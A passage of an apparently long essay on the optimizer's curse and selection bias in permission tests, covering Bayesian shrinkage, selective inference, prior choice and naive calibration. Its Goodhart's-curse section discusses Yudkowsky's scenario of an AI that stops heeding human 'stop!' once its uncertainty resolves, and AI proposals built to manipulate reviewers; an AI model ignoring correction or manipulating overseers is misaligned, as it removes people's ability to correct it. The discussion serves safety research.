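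In the simple story, noise in the margins lets prohibited actions pass, and ranking by value then finds them. This planner differs in two ways that probably explain its caution. First, it judges a path by its worst step. If each of the eight steps in a path has its own error, the lowest of the eight averages 1.42 standard deviations below zero, so noise makes a path look more dangerous than it is. Choosing among many paths pulls in the other direction, but not by much. If 1,200 paths were all equally safe at every step, the luckiest would look only about 0.3 standard deviations too safe, whereas it would look about 3.3 too safe if each path had just one error. (If one step passes much closer to the obstacle than the rest, that step's error matters most and the usual overestimate returns.)

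Second, when some paths pass every filter, the planner ranks them by their margin on the lowest-priority limit, not by a separate measure of value, so it behaves more like the earlier agent that chose the safest-looking action and seldom did anything prohibited. Noise would probably be more dangerous in a planner that judged each path once and then took the fastest one that passed.

The wrong model of motion caused violations because the planner measured distances correctly but along a path the body would not follow, so more accurate distances could not have prevented them. The planner with margins learned from half the area also had to judge unfamiliar places, but its errors there made it too cautious. Extrapolation can therefore err in either direction. Excessive caution mostly reduces progress, but an agent that ranks options by value can commit a violation if it wrongly judges just one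 attractive option to be permitted.

A harder task, in which a simulated robot pushes a block past an obstacle partly in its lane, also gave mixed results. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over staying in the lane, replacing exact information with learned predictions raised the share of steps that violated the obstacle limit from 0.5% to 10.4%. When the lane had priority, the same change reduced lane violations from 10.3% to 3.2%. The comparison is rough because the learned version had to predict the motion as well as the margins, used different planner settings, and varied widely across its 20 runs.

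## When Bayesian estimates survive the selection

An agent that knows roughly how its options vary and how noisy its estimates are can correct for selection before it chooses. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy for the optimizer's curse. It also works for judgments of what is permitted, provided that the agent conditions its probability of a violation on everything it uses to choose, including how valuable each action is.

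### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule and then to rank the options by the averages of their posteriors. Suppose the true margins have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $s$. If both follow bell curves, the posterior average for an option with estimated margin $\hat m$ is

$$E[m \mid \hat m] \;=\; \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\hat m-\mu).$$

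The fraction is the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences between options. Noisier estimates make the fraction smaller and move each estimate further toward the prior mean, an adjustment called shrinkage.

The same formula applies to values. In titotal's simulation of thirty charities, the fraction is 0.8 and the highest estimate averages about 228 lives. Shrinkage reduces that by a fifth, or 46 lives, which is the average overestimate.

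Shrinkage also gives a probability of violation. Suppose Gary knows that the cars on sale have an average margin of zero with a standard deviation of 4, the same as the standard deviation of his mechanic's errors. An estimated margin of +3 then shrinks to +1.5. The posterior has a standard deviation of 2.8, so there is a 30% chance that the car is over the limit. To get that chance down to 5%, Gary would need an estimated margin of at least 9.3, so his mechanic would have to report less than one accident per 100,000 trips.

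If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option ranks first. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is exactly right. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Someone who knew that boxes usually hold 45 coins, give or take 5, would shrink the 60 to about 49 and take the box labeled 50.

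Choosing by posterior averages leads to better choices as well as more accurate forecasts. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof. With the right prior, an option's posterior average is what the option is worth on average, given the estimates. The agent always picks the option with the highest posterior average, so no other way of using the same estimates can do better on average.

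Unbiased estimates can still need correcting. A raw estimate is right on average for a given true margin, but Gary doesn't know the true margin when he chooses. He knows the readings, so he needs a figure that is right on average given the readings. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning". A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* was puzzled because the curse seemed to break the rule that the average of conditional averages is the overall average. The rule holds for posterior averages, but the curse arises because the agent uses raw estimates instead.

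### The guarantee for permission

The argument for permission is short. Let $D$ be all the evidence that the agent's choice depends on: the estimated margins, the values and anything else it considers, for every option. For each option, the agent works out the probability of a violation given all of this,

$$q_i = P(m_i < 0 \mid D),$$

and then chooses an option $c$ by any rule that uses only $D$. Given the evidence, there is nothing random left about which option it chooses. The probability that the chosen action is prohibited is therefore the probability the agent has already stated for that action, $q_c$. Averaging over all the evidence the agent might have had gives

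$$P(m_c < 0) \;=\; E\big[P(m_c<0 \mid D)\big] \;=\; E[q_c].$$

So the violation rate equals the average stated probability of the chosen actions. If the permission test lets through only actions with $q_i$ of at most 5%, the violation rate cannot exceed 5%. (This leaves out the occasions when nothing passes, which the agent can also tell from $D$.)

The proof doesn't assume bell curves, independent errors or unbiased estimates. It allows any number of options and any relationship between value and wrongness. An agent could search through a million plans, take the most valuable one that passes, and still break the rule at most 5% of the time. It could also settle ties by flipping a coin, since the result gives no information about the margins.

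The same reasoning applies to severity. If an agent follows Barrington's rule and calculates the expected disvalue of broken duties from all the evidence it uses, its chosen actions will do as much harm on average as it calculated, and that average will stay under the limit.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the prior matches how often different margins occur. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, accepts Smith and Winkler's result but questions where the probabilities come from. The second assumption is that $D$ includes everything the choice uses. It may also include evidence that the ranking ignores, if that evidence improves the probabilities. But if the agent chooses partly on evidence left out of the probabilities, the proof fails, because the choice may then carry information about the margin.

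### Being the best of ten

The proof does not correct for the chosen option having ranked highest, which conflicts with ordinary statistical practice. If a researcher tests ten varieties of wheat and reports the yield of the best one, classical methods require a correction for choosing it after seeing the results. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesian methods need no such correction. A posterior is "already fully conditioned on the data", so it is the same whether the researcher chose the variety in advance or because of its yield.

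*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drug testing. In each of 1,000 runs, Senn drew the true effects of ten drugs from a bell curve with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4. He picked one drug at random in half of the runs and the drug with the highest observed effect in the other half. For each group, he then fitted a line predicting true effects from observed ones. The shrinkage formula gives a slope of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. The fitted slope was 0.19 for the drugs picked at random and 0.20 for the winners, a difference due to chance. An observed effect of 4 therefore points to a true effect of about 0.8, whether or not it was the highest of ten.

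This is consistent with the finding that the curse gets worse with more options. In this model, the highest of ten observed effects averages 3.4, and shrinkage lowers it by 2.8. The highest of 1,000 averages 7.2, and shrinkage lowers it by 5.8. The correction grows because the winning estimate is more extreme, so the agent doesn't need to adjust separately for the number of options.

The prior makes the other nine drugs irrelevant, as Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, though many people find this hard to believe. Someone who can state the exact distribution of true effects claims to know as much as if they had already tested thousands of drugs on enormous samples. Even 1,000 true effects drawn from a bell curve give only a rough picture of its shape. Nine more noisy results add very little to that knowledge.

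### When the other options matter

Few people know that much about a new kind of drug. Senn therefore also considered drugs from one chemical class whose average effect is uncertain. The other drugs in the class provide evidence about that average, and so about the winner. Statisticians call such a model hierarchical because it has a prior for the class as well as for each drug within it. Gelman and his colleagues also used a hierarchical model in their work on the optimizer's curse, as did Smith and Winkler.

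In Senn's numerical example, the prior mean is 0, the true effects have a total variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The best drug has an observed effect of 3, and the others average 1. If a researcher has tested 100 drugs, his formula gives these posterior averages for the best one:

| Share of the variance that comes from differences within the class | Posterior average for the best drug |
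|---|---|
| 0 (all drugs in the class are equally good) | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.19 |
| 1 (the class tells us nothing) | 2.00 |

When the drugs are all equally good, the best result is almost pure luck, and the best drug's posterior average is close to the average of the others. When the drugs differ a good deal, results from the rest of the class can raise the estimate, because the other drugs also did better than the prior predicted. The observed effect of the best drug is 3 in every row, and so is the posterior for a drug tested alone. A researcher testing one drug doesn't need to know how much of the variance lies within the class, but with 100 drugs it can change the estimate by a factor of two.

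Dawid's claim still holds in this model. The posterior for a drug with an observed effect of 3 is the same whether the researcher chose it before or after seeing the results, although it does depend on how well the other 99 drugs did. An agent that judges permission therefore often has to include in $D$ the reports on the options it rejects. If Gary's twenty cars all came from one factory and the mechanic found nineteen of them dangerous, a good report on the twentieth should reassure Gary much less than it would if he had no other reports.

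### Reports that someone left out

Selection matters when the agent sees only part of the evidence used to make the selection. Senn gives the example of a researcher who takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the group with the highest average. All ten groups are measurements of the same thing, so a Bayesian who sees only the highest group has to allow for the other nine.

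Suppose a car's true margin and the inspection errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the prior mean is zero. A dealer shows Gary a report with an estimated margin of 2. If it is the only report, the posterior mean is 1 and the probability of a violation is 8%. If the dealer had the car inspected ten times and shows him only the best report, the posterior mean is about 0.4 and the probability is about 23%. A correct Bayesian calculation gives both answers, because "one inspection found 2" and "the best of ten inspections found 2" are different evidence.

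Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, turns this into a general objection to Dawid. He argues that Dawid's claim holds for "random" parameters but not for "fixed" ones. If a parameter is random, the filter discards the thing being measured along with its measurement, and the next candidate is a new one. If it is fixed, the same thing stays in place and the filter acts only on its measurements.

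His example is a student whose ability and test score follow the model just used for the car. Colleges admit students who score above zero. A professor who picks an admitted student with a score of 1 should estimate that student's ability at 0.5, the usual posterior average. Weak students seldom score above zero, so few of them are in the class. Suppose instead that every student, however weak, gets a score drawn from the part of that student's score distribution above zero. A score of 1 is then much weaker evidence of ability, and the estimate falls to about 0.1.

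Woody, Madrid-Padilla and Scott (2018) give a more natural case in *Optimal post-selection inference for sparse signals*. Many laboratories study each question, journals publish only large effects, and the first laboratory to find one publishes it. Every question eventually has a published result, even if the true effect is tiny. A reader should shrink such a result more than if each question had been studied once and most had no published result.

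Yekutieli also applied his distinction to Senn's drugs. He argued that a compound's effect is probably a fixed parameter, because it stays the same however often someone tests the compound. For two drugs with observed effects of 0 and 2 and a noise variance of 4, Senn's method estimates the better drug's effect at 0.4. Yekutieli's adjustment lowers this to 0.16.

The adjustment seems right for the journals but not for a researcher who tests two drugs once and sees both results. An effect can be constant without anyone having repeated the test until a particular drug came out on top. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, likewise doubt that we can call a parameter fixed or random without describing the process that produced the data, which they consider partly a matter of choice. For the journals, the adjusted posterior is correct for a reader who sees the published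 result and knows how it came to be published. A reader who also had every unpublished result could use them all and need no adjustment. Yekutieli's objection therefore limits Dawid's claim to posteriors that use all the data behind the selection, and the proof for permission already requires this.

An agent can easily break this requirement by being persistent. The 12-accident car has a true margin of −2. To pass Gary's 5% test it needs an estimated margin of 9.3, and it has about a 0.2% chance of reaching that in one inspection. But if Gary has the car inspected again whenever it fails and throws away the old reports, it has about an even chance of passing within 300 inspections. The report that clears it will appear to show a risk of at most 5%. If he had kept the others, they would have shown beyond reasonable doubt that the car was over the limit.

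### Right on average over which cases?

Rasines and Young agree that the ordinary posterior is correct when the filter discards whole cases, but they would still adjust it. In one of their simulations, a researcher studies an effect further only if a first measurement is clearly positive. The ordinary posterior's 90% intervals contain the true effect 90% of the time, averaged over all the effects the researcher might study, but much less often when the true effect is small. Adjusting for selection largely fixes this and lengthens the intervals only slightly, from an average of 0.52 to 0.55. Rasines and Young see the adjustment as protection against a wrong prior and against repeated studies of the same effect.

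Woody and colleagues report a more extreme example, in which 90% of the true effects are exactly zero. Their 90% Bayesian intervals contain the true value 90% of the time on average, but less than half the time when the effect is very strong.

The guarantee for permission is also an average. It limits prohibited actions to 5% of those chosen over the whole range of situations that the prior describes. An agent could meet this limit overall and still often choose prohibited actions in some rare type of case that its evidence doesn't distinguish from the rest. This may be acceptable if the same people bear the risks and receive the benefits throughout, but it would be harder to defend if the rare cases all involved the same victims.

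Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, describe the posterior from a medical trial as calibrated to a "universe" of trials, which one could build by repeatedly drawing a true effect from the prior and then drawing data. In their example, two investigators have identical data, but one planned to collect all of it regardless, while the other would have stopped halfway if the early results had been good enough. Kristensen and Parner show that both investigators should draw the same conclusion, as Bayesians usually hold, only if the stopping threshold is unrelated to the true effect across the universe of trials. If the threshold is related to the effect, it is itself evidence, and a posterior that allows for this makes a correction much like the classical one.

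Permission tests can raise the same issue. If a regulator sets stricter limits for car models it privately suspects are dangerous, a strict limit is evidence about the model, and Gary's probability of a violation should reflect it.

### A 5% test with a 71% violation rate

An agent can also leave out readily available evidence. In the earlier model, true margins and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and a quarter of the actions with positive estimated margins are prohibited. Suppose the agent uses a better test that calculates the probability of a violation from each option's estimated margin and allows only options for which it is at most 5%. This requires an estimated margin of at least 2.33.

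In this model, the agent's prior and calculation are correct, and the stated probabilities that actions are prohibited are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. An action passes if its stated probability is below 5%, so 5% of actions pass. Their stated probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 5% and average 2.5%, which matches the share of passing actions that are prohibited. If an action's value is unrelated to how far its stated probability falls below the limit, the most valuable passing action also has a 2.5% chance of being prohibited, however many actions the agent considers.

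Now suppose that value is the negative of the true margin. An option has a 5% chance of passing, and a passing option has a 2.5% chance of being prohibited, so the chance that an option is prohibited and passes is 0.125%. The agent prefers such an option to any permitted one, so with $n$ options it commits a violation with probability

$$1-(1-0.00125)^n .$$

The agent chooses a prohibited action about 12% of the time with 100 options and 71% of the time with 1,000, although it never gives its chosen action more than a 5% probability of being prohibited. With 100 options, at least one passes more than 99% of the time. With 1,000 options, about fifty pass and on average only 1.25 of them are prohibited, but the agent picks a prohibited option whenever one passes.

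The test fails because it uses only the estimated margin, while the choice also uses value. An agent that knew how value was related to the true margin could calculate $P(m_i<0 \mid \hat m_i, v_i)$ instead. In this extreme case, it could infer an option's true margin exactly from its value, so it would never commit a violation. It could also clear every permitted option, so half of all options would pass instead of 5%.

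A weaker relationship shows more clearly how the corrected test works. Suppose value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with the true margin is −0.5. With 1,000 options, the test based on the estimated margin alone leads to a violation rate of about 13%. The test that also uses value requires

$$\hat m_i \;\ge\; 2.51 + 0.67\,v_i .$$

The required estimated margin is 2.51 for an action of average value, 3.85 for one two standard deviations more valuable, and 1.18 for one two standard deviations less valuable. The violation rate falls to about 3% and stays below 5% however many options the agent adds, but the average value of the chosen action also falls, from about 1.4 to 0.7.

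Barrington's rule was supposed to ignore value at this step. The Bayesian estimate uses it, but only as evidence about the margin and not as a reason for accepting risk. The limit stays at 5% for every action. When more valuable actions tend to be more wrong, an attractive action has to meet a higher standard of evidence, whereas letting its benefits outweigh the constraint would lower that standard.

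Suppose a company's lawyers estimate the probability that each plan is legal without knowing its expected profit, and the board then picks the most profitable plan they cleared. Even if each estimate is reasonable, the board can break the law far more often than you would expect from the estimates. The lawyers should know the expected profit, and perhaps also how many plans the company rejected and why. They can treat someone else's profit estimate as evidence instead of making their own.

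Using all the evidence helps even when one mistake affects both judgments, as with the mechanic who overrated certain tires. In the simplest version of that example, where only the shared error made some options look more valuable than others, a 5% test based on the margin alone would still let the violation rate climb toward 50% as the number of options grew. But an agent that understood the connection could infer the error from the estimate of value and subtract it. In practice, someone with such a mistaken belief usually doesn't know it is mistaken.

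Probabilities can thus be calibrated over all the actions an agent considers, and even over all those that pass, without being calibrated over those it chooses. A simulation by Yekutieli shows how large the gap can be even without any ranking by value. He generated 100,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, and a noisy measurement of each. He then computed 95% intervals by a standard method with a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible beforehand. These intervals contained 95.1% of all the true effects, but only 65.4% of the 932 he selected because their measurements stood out most. When he replaced the flat prior with the distribution that had generated the effects, the intervals contained 95.3% of the selected effects, with no further correction for selection.

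## Where the prior comes from and what happens if it is wrong

The Bayesian guarantee for permission assumes that the agent's prior matches how often options have each margin. Gary could take his prior from accident statistics for the cars on sale, but nobody keeps such statistics on how far promises, deceptions or risky plans lie from a moral line. To form a prior over permissibility, an agent has to decide which acts to count as similar, how many of those are wrong and how noisy its own judgment is, and a mistake about any of these can bring the curse back.

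### Similar to which acts?

Suppose a company's lawyers want to estimate the chance that a new tax scheme is illegal before they study the details. They could compare it with everything the company's accountants do, with all the schemes that tax advisers sell, or only with schemes that promise equally large savings. Each comparison is reasonable, and each may give a different base rate. If 10% of similar schemes are illegal, the lawyers need evidence that is about twice as likely for a legal scheme as for an illegal one to bring the chance of illegality down to 5%. If 50% are illegal, the evidence has to be 19 times as likely, and if 90% are, 171 times.

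Narrowing the class of past cases makes it fit the scheme better but leaves fewer cases, so the base rate is less certain. Most cases in a broad class may be unlike anything a search for savings would find.

In the earlier model, true margins and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the agent takes its prior from everyday acts, whose margins average +1, so that 16% of them are prohibited, but its search turns up options whose margins average −1, so that 84% of them are prohibited. A 5% test then requires an estimated margin of only 1.33 with the everyday prior, compared with 3.33 with the right prior. Even before the agent ranks the options by value, 27% of those that pass its test are prohibited, though it gives them an average probability of 2.5%.

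### When judgment is noisier than the agent thinks

Now let the agent have the right prior, with true margins that average zero, and the wrong idea of its own noise. The errors really have a standard deviation of 1, but it believes the figure is $s'$. It therefore calculates a posterior mean of $\hat m/(1+s'^2)$ and a posterior standard deviation of $s'/\sqrt{1+s'^2}$, and its 5% test requires

$$\hat m \;\ge\; 1.645\, s'\sqrt{1+s'^2}.$$

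| Noise the agent believes in | Estimated margin required | Share of options that pass | Prohibited share of passing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 26% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 1.54 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 (correct) | 2.33 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 4.45 | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 7.36 | 1 in 10 million | practically 0 |

In the top row, the agent gives the actions that pass an average probability of about 1% of being prohibited, but 13% of them are. It multiplies each estimated margin by 0.8 when it should multiply by 0.5, so 60% of the original overestimate remains. That leaves an average overestimate of 0.65 for the option with the highest of ten estimates, and 1.4 for the highest of 1,000. A correct posterior needs no adjustment for the number of options, but with a wrong one, the error grows as the agent considers more options. An agent that assumes too much noise has the opposite problem and hardly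 ever finds an action it considers permitted.

A prior that is too wide has the same harmful effect. If the agent knows its noise but thinks true margins vary twice as much as they do, it also multiplies its estimates by 0.8. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats this as the usual case, because people who know little tend to hold priors wider than the truth, so the Bayesian correction removes only part of the bias. The paper suggests falling back on a hierarchical prior, but the estimates used to fit that prior show only their total spread, which mixes real differences with errors. Repeated judgments of the same act can help separate out some of the noise, but not mistakes that the judgments share.

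The noise may also vary with the estimate. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar, has published a model on its blog for very rough estimates, whose error is as large as the estimate itself. In this model, raising an estimate beyond a certain point lowers the adjusted figure, because an implausibly good result is more likely to contain a mistake. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of $x$ shrinks to $x/(1+x^2)$, which is highest at $x=1$. If estimated margins behaved like this, the probability of a violation would never fall below 16%, and no action could pass a 5% test however safe it looked. GiveWell intends the model only for back-of-the-envelope estimates, but many moral judgments are probably no more precise than that.

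### A wide search finds the flaws

So far, the agent has made the same mistake about every option. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is more worried about mistakes that affect only a few options. He coined the term Goodhart's curse for a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law, in which an agent that optimizes a proxy for what we value tends to find the options for which the proxy is too high. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, applies this to Smith and Winkler's remedy. If the prior or the variance estimates contain a large flaw somewhere, a search over a very wide space of options can be expected to find it.

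For example, suppose the agent assumes that its errors have a standard deviation of 1, which is true for 99% of options. For the other 1%, which it can't tell apart from the rest, the standard deviation is 3. The agent chooses the option that looks safest. In the original model, violations became rarer as the search grew, falling from about 1% with 100 options to 0.1% with 1,000. With the larger errors included, the rate rises from about 5% with 100 options to 14% with 1,000 and 20% with 10,000. In the search of 10,000, the chosen option nearly always comes from the 1% with larger errors, and the agent typically puts the probability that this option is prohibited below one in a million.

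Some flaws do not attract the search in this way. If the agent overestimates the noise for some options, or has too pessimistic a prior about them, it will rank them lower and merely miss some opportunities. Small flaws may also do little harm. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an agent that examines a very large number of options and wrongly considers some of them well understood.

### Why learning closes only one gap

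An agent could treat its current view as provisional and improve it as it learns. Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes three things. $V$ is what we actually value. $T$ is the formal target that the designers tell the agent to pursue, in the hope that it captures $V$. $U$ is the agent's current estimate of $T$. The total error is then

$$U - V \;=\; (U - T) + (T - V).$$

Evidence about $T$ shrinks the first term but not the second, because the second is a mistake in what the agent is trying to learn.

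Gary's unmarked speed limit illustrates this. Suppose he defines the limit as the speed above which the police stop drivers. They stop drivers above 95 km/h, but the legal limit is 80. At first his estimate of the police threshold is 95 with a standard deviation of 10. He accepts a 5% chance of being stopped, so he drives at about 79, just inside the law. After many trips the standard deviation is down to 1, and he drives at 93. He has learned the police threshold correctly, and his chance of being stopped is still 5%. But only his uncertainty about that threshold had kept him under the legal limit, and he now breaks the law on every trip.

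Yudkowsky's example has the same structure. Designers define human values in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say as evidence and listens when they warn it not to kill the housecat. Later it scans a brain in detail and resolves its uncertainty. If the definition was faulty, the optimum might be giving people heroin. The AI would no longer treat shouts of "stop!" as evidence about its target, because it would no longer have the moral uncertainty that had protected people from the faulty definition.

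Designers might try to make the AI's uncertainty about the target permanent, but if no evidence can reduce that uncertainty, human protests can't either. They could also make the AI so averse to risk that it avoids everything that might be bad under some reasonable view. Yudkowsky thinks that enough caution to cover every real error might stop the AI from ever acting. The bottom row of the table shows a simple version of this problem, where doubling the assumed noise leaves one option in ten million. The programmers might then switch the caution off for cases that seem safe, and the search would select for flaws in their idea of a safe case.

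The three levels show that learning is not enough in general, but not how large the gap between $T$ and $V$ is. The gap may be small for some permissions. For example, a company whose target is "what the courts would allow" can consult the same courts that settle the question, although what the courts allow may still be immoral.

Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 blog post, quotes this admission and offers a partial answer, the theorem about light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues published the following year. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, in which case strong selection may be useless but is never worse than choosing at random. A reviewer of the post found independence implausible, citing what amounts to extremal Goodhart.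 For example, a reader would usually judge an AI's safety proposal well, but perhaps not if the proposal was designed to manipulate the reader. The theorem therefore covers random noise but not the flawed definitions that worry Yudkowsky most.

### Is a precise prior realistic?

Coverage Critic, a former GiveWell analyst, objects to the Bayesian remedy for a more practical reason in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst agrees that the remedy may work very well for an organization with plenty of data on both its estimates and the true results, but charity evaluators seldom have such data. Few programs have had their impact rigorously measured, and many of the causes are new.

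The title borrows a term from David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions*, on the website Meaningness. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder or even impossible. On this view, the messy problem is choosing well under uncertainty, and the tidy one is writing down the right prior first.

The essay calls many of the numbers people supply "hazy probabilities". If you asked a group of atheists for the probability that an all-powerful god exists, some might answer 10%, others 1% and others 0.001%. These are all low, but a decision model's output could change completely depending on which one was used. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve this, since "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Suppose a vitamin has large benefits at one dose and a program hands out three times as much. The essay suggests talking to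 vitamin experts rather than assuming the benefit is equally likely to grow faster or slower than the dose.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had proposed an intuitive prior. He wrote that his brain draws on information from many reference classes, and that a formal prior that counted only what he could name might be less accurate. The essay accepts that intuitions deserve weight but doubts that they are priors. Anyone who could draw the distribution could do the calculation, even if the distribution was poorly justified. The essay recommends checking whether an option looks good under several different models, testing models where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject.

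When *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defended the Bayesian remedy. He argued that once an agent has corrected for the curse using everything it knows, its estimates will still contain errors, but it can no longer predict their direction. Any particular prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend, and the correction could as easily be too large as too small. He also asked how anyone would correct for the curse without using probabilities at least implicitly. Counting the models under which an option looks good does not avoid the curse, because the option with the highest count will tend to have been lucky in its models.

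Another commenter replied that Smith and Winkler's proof for the Bayesian remedy in *The optimizer's curse* works for any prior, so it guarantees only that the agent will not be disappointed on average over its own prior, which need not resemble the world. In his example, an agent wants to pick the coin most likely to land heads out of nine. It knows that one lands heads 70% of the time. The other eight are fair, but the agent doesn't know this and considers every rate of heads equally likely. It flips each coin twice. If at least one of the eight lands heads both times, the agent expects that coin to land heads 75% of the time and prefers it to the 70% coin. This happens 90% of the time, so the agent picks the best coin only 10% of the time, less often than if it had chosen at random.

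The first commenter answered that the example relies on information the agent lacks, and that anyone who thought the coins were normal would start with a prior close to one half. That is a fair answer for coins, because everyone knows a lot about them. It helps much less with unfamiliar acts, where the agent may have no better prior to use.

The shrinkage formula can settle part of this dispute. Let $w$ be the correct shrinkage factor and $w'$ the one the agent uses, and suppose it has the right prior mean $\mu$. The average overestimate of an option with estimated margin $\hat m$ is then

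$$(w' - w)(\hat m - \mu),$$

compared with $(1-w)(\hat m-\mu)$ if the agent doesn't shrink at all. So shrinking reduces the size of the bias unless the agent shrinks by more than twice the correct amount. This supports the defender, since a rough prior with a sensible mean will usually do better than none.

A bad prior mean can undo the benefit. In the model with equal noise and spread, an agent that believes fewer than 1% of actions are prohibited will allow some actions whose estimated margin is negative, so its 5% test is laxer than requiring an estimated margin of at least zero.

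The critics' point also matters more for permission than for charity. A ranking of charities can be right even if the prior is poor, but a permission test compares a probability with a fixed limit, so the probability itself has to be right. In the example above, an agent that removes 40% of the bias still permits too much, and 13% of the actions it lets through are violations. The agent can at least test each action under several reasonable priors. If the action passes under all of them, the choice of prior hardly matters, but if it passes under only some, the agent can't rely on the 5% figure.

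GiveWell's practice shows how hard it is to find out who is right. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, Adam Salisbury explains that GiveWell's researchers adjust individual inputs by judgment, without formal priors. One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, partly because nobody has replicated the result and the children gained little schooling. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements and takes the results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. Salisbury thinks these adjustments make the estimates more accurate, but says GiveWell doesn't know, because it typically doesn't observe the true values. He also warns that adding a general penalty for uncertainty would correct the same estimates twice.

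### Learning from the actions already taken

An agent without a prior might try to learn the size of its bias from experience. It could check how much it had overestimated the margins of the actions it took, and subtract the average overestimate from its next estimate. Planners do something similar in reference class forecasting, which adjusts the forecast for a new project by the average error on similar past ones. Britain's Department for Transport has used it for large projects.

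But the records cover only actions that passed. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) studies what happens when a decision-maker keeps correcting for errors found in records that its own decisions have filtered. The correction raises the threshold, so the next records contain only higher estimates. Those estimates are too high by an even larger amount, which seems to justify a larger correction.

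In the model with equal noise and spread, the agent starts by allowing any action with an estimated margin of at least zero. Suppose that in each round it replaces this threshold with the average overestimate in its latest records, and that it learns the true margin of every action that passed:

| Round | Threshold | Average overestimate in the records | Prohibited share of passing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
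| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Eventually | 0.87 | 0.87 | 14% |

The estimates are unbiased throughout, but the apparent bias grows by more than half. The process stops at the point where

$$b \;=\; E[\hat m - m \mid \hat m \ge b].$$

Antler and Bachi prove that the process converges under mild conditions, and that the perceived bias is at least as large as the true bias of the estimates. The perceived bias is smaller if some of the decision-makers who add to the records are Bayesians who know the real distribution, but it remains even when nearly all of them are, because Bayesians also favor options with high estimates.

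One of their examples shows how the correction can be worse than no correction. An entrepreneur considers projects whose revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The estimate is exact with probability $p$ and otherwise a random number from the same range. If $p$ is 0.6 and a project costs 0.4, someone who trusts the estimates will accept any project with an estimate of at least 0.4. The naive correction raises this threshold to 0.5. But a Bayesian would lower it to 0.33, because a random project is worth 0.5 on average and a low estimate is often a random number. The naive entrepreneur therefore rejects projects that would be profitable on average.

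The correction can also help. If revenue and error both follow a standard bell curve and a project costs 1, the Bayesian threshold is 2, and trusting the estimates would set it at 1. The naive correction overshoots to about 2.56, which is still better than 1. (Antler and Bachi put the figure slightly below 2.34, but their equation gives 2.56.)

They call the result pessimistic because they compare it with the threshold that maximizes average profit. A permission test has a different standard. The table's naive threshold of 0.87 is stricter than necessary if the agent only wants a positive average margin, but a 5% test in the same model requires a threshold of 2.33. An agent that had corrected for its average past error might believe it was being cautious even though 14% of the actions that passed its test were prohibited.

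The contents of the records also matter. Antler and Bachi compare their result with a model by Philippe Jehiel in which the records show how past projects turned out but not the estimates that led to their approval. The entrepreneur makes new estimates of the old projects and looks at those that resemble the current one. These projects had passed an earlier test, so they did better than an untested project with the same estimate would. The entrepreneur therefore becomes too optimistic and sets the threshold too low. A company that kept a list of its approved plans but discarded the legal opinions on them could make the same mistake about its next plan.

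If the company keeps the opinions, it can improve on subtracting an average by fitting a line that predicts true margins from estimated ones, as Senn did for his drugs. Selecting cases by their estimates doesn't distort this line if the relationship is straight. If the relationship is curved, Antler and Bachi show that the fitted line can make the threshold too high or too low, depending on the direction of the curve.

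All of this assumes that the agent eventually learns the true margins of the actions it took, but often it learns very little about them. Suppose Gary makes 500 trips in a car that causes 12 fatal accidents per 100,000 trips. He has a 94% chance of having no fatal accidents, compared with 96% in a permitted car that causes 8 per 100,000, so a clean record is almost no evidence that his car is within the limit of 10. Moral permissibility can be even harder to observe, because an undiscovered lie looks the same in the records as an honest statement. If only a third of violations are discovered, a violation rate of 25% will appear to be about 8%, and an agent that learns from the apparent rate will relax its test.

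But the company can have a plan examined more closely without carrying it out. It could ask an independent lawyer to study a random sample of all the plans it considered, including those it rejected. The lawyer could also be wrong, but the company's choices would not determine which plans were in the sample.

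## Safety margins and guarantees that allow for the selection

An agent without a trustworthy prior over true margins can still guard against the bias that selection causes. It can keep a safety margin wide enough for all the actions it considered, check its choice against fresh evidence, or stay close to behavior whose record it knows. Each of these methods leads the agent to refuse some permitted actions.

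### Three rules for staying within a budget

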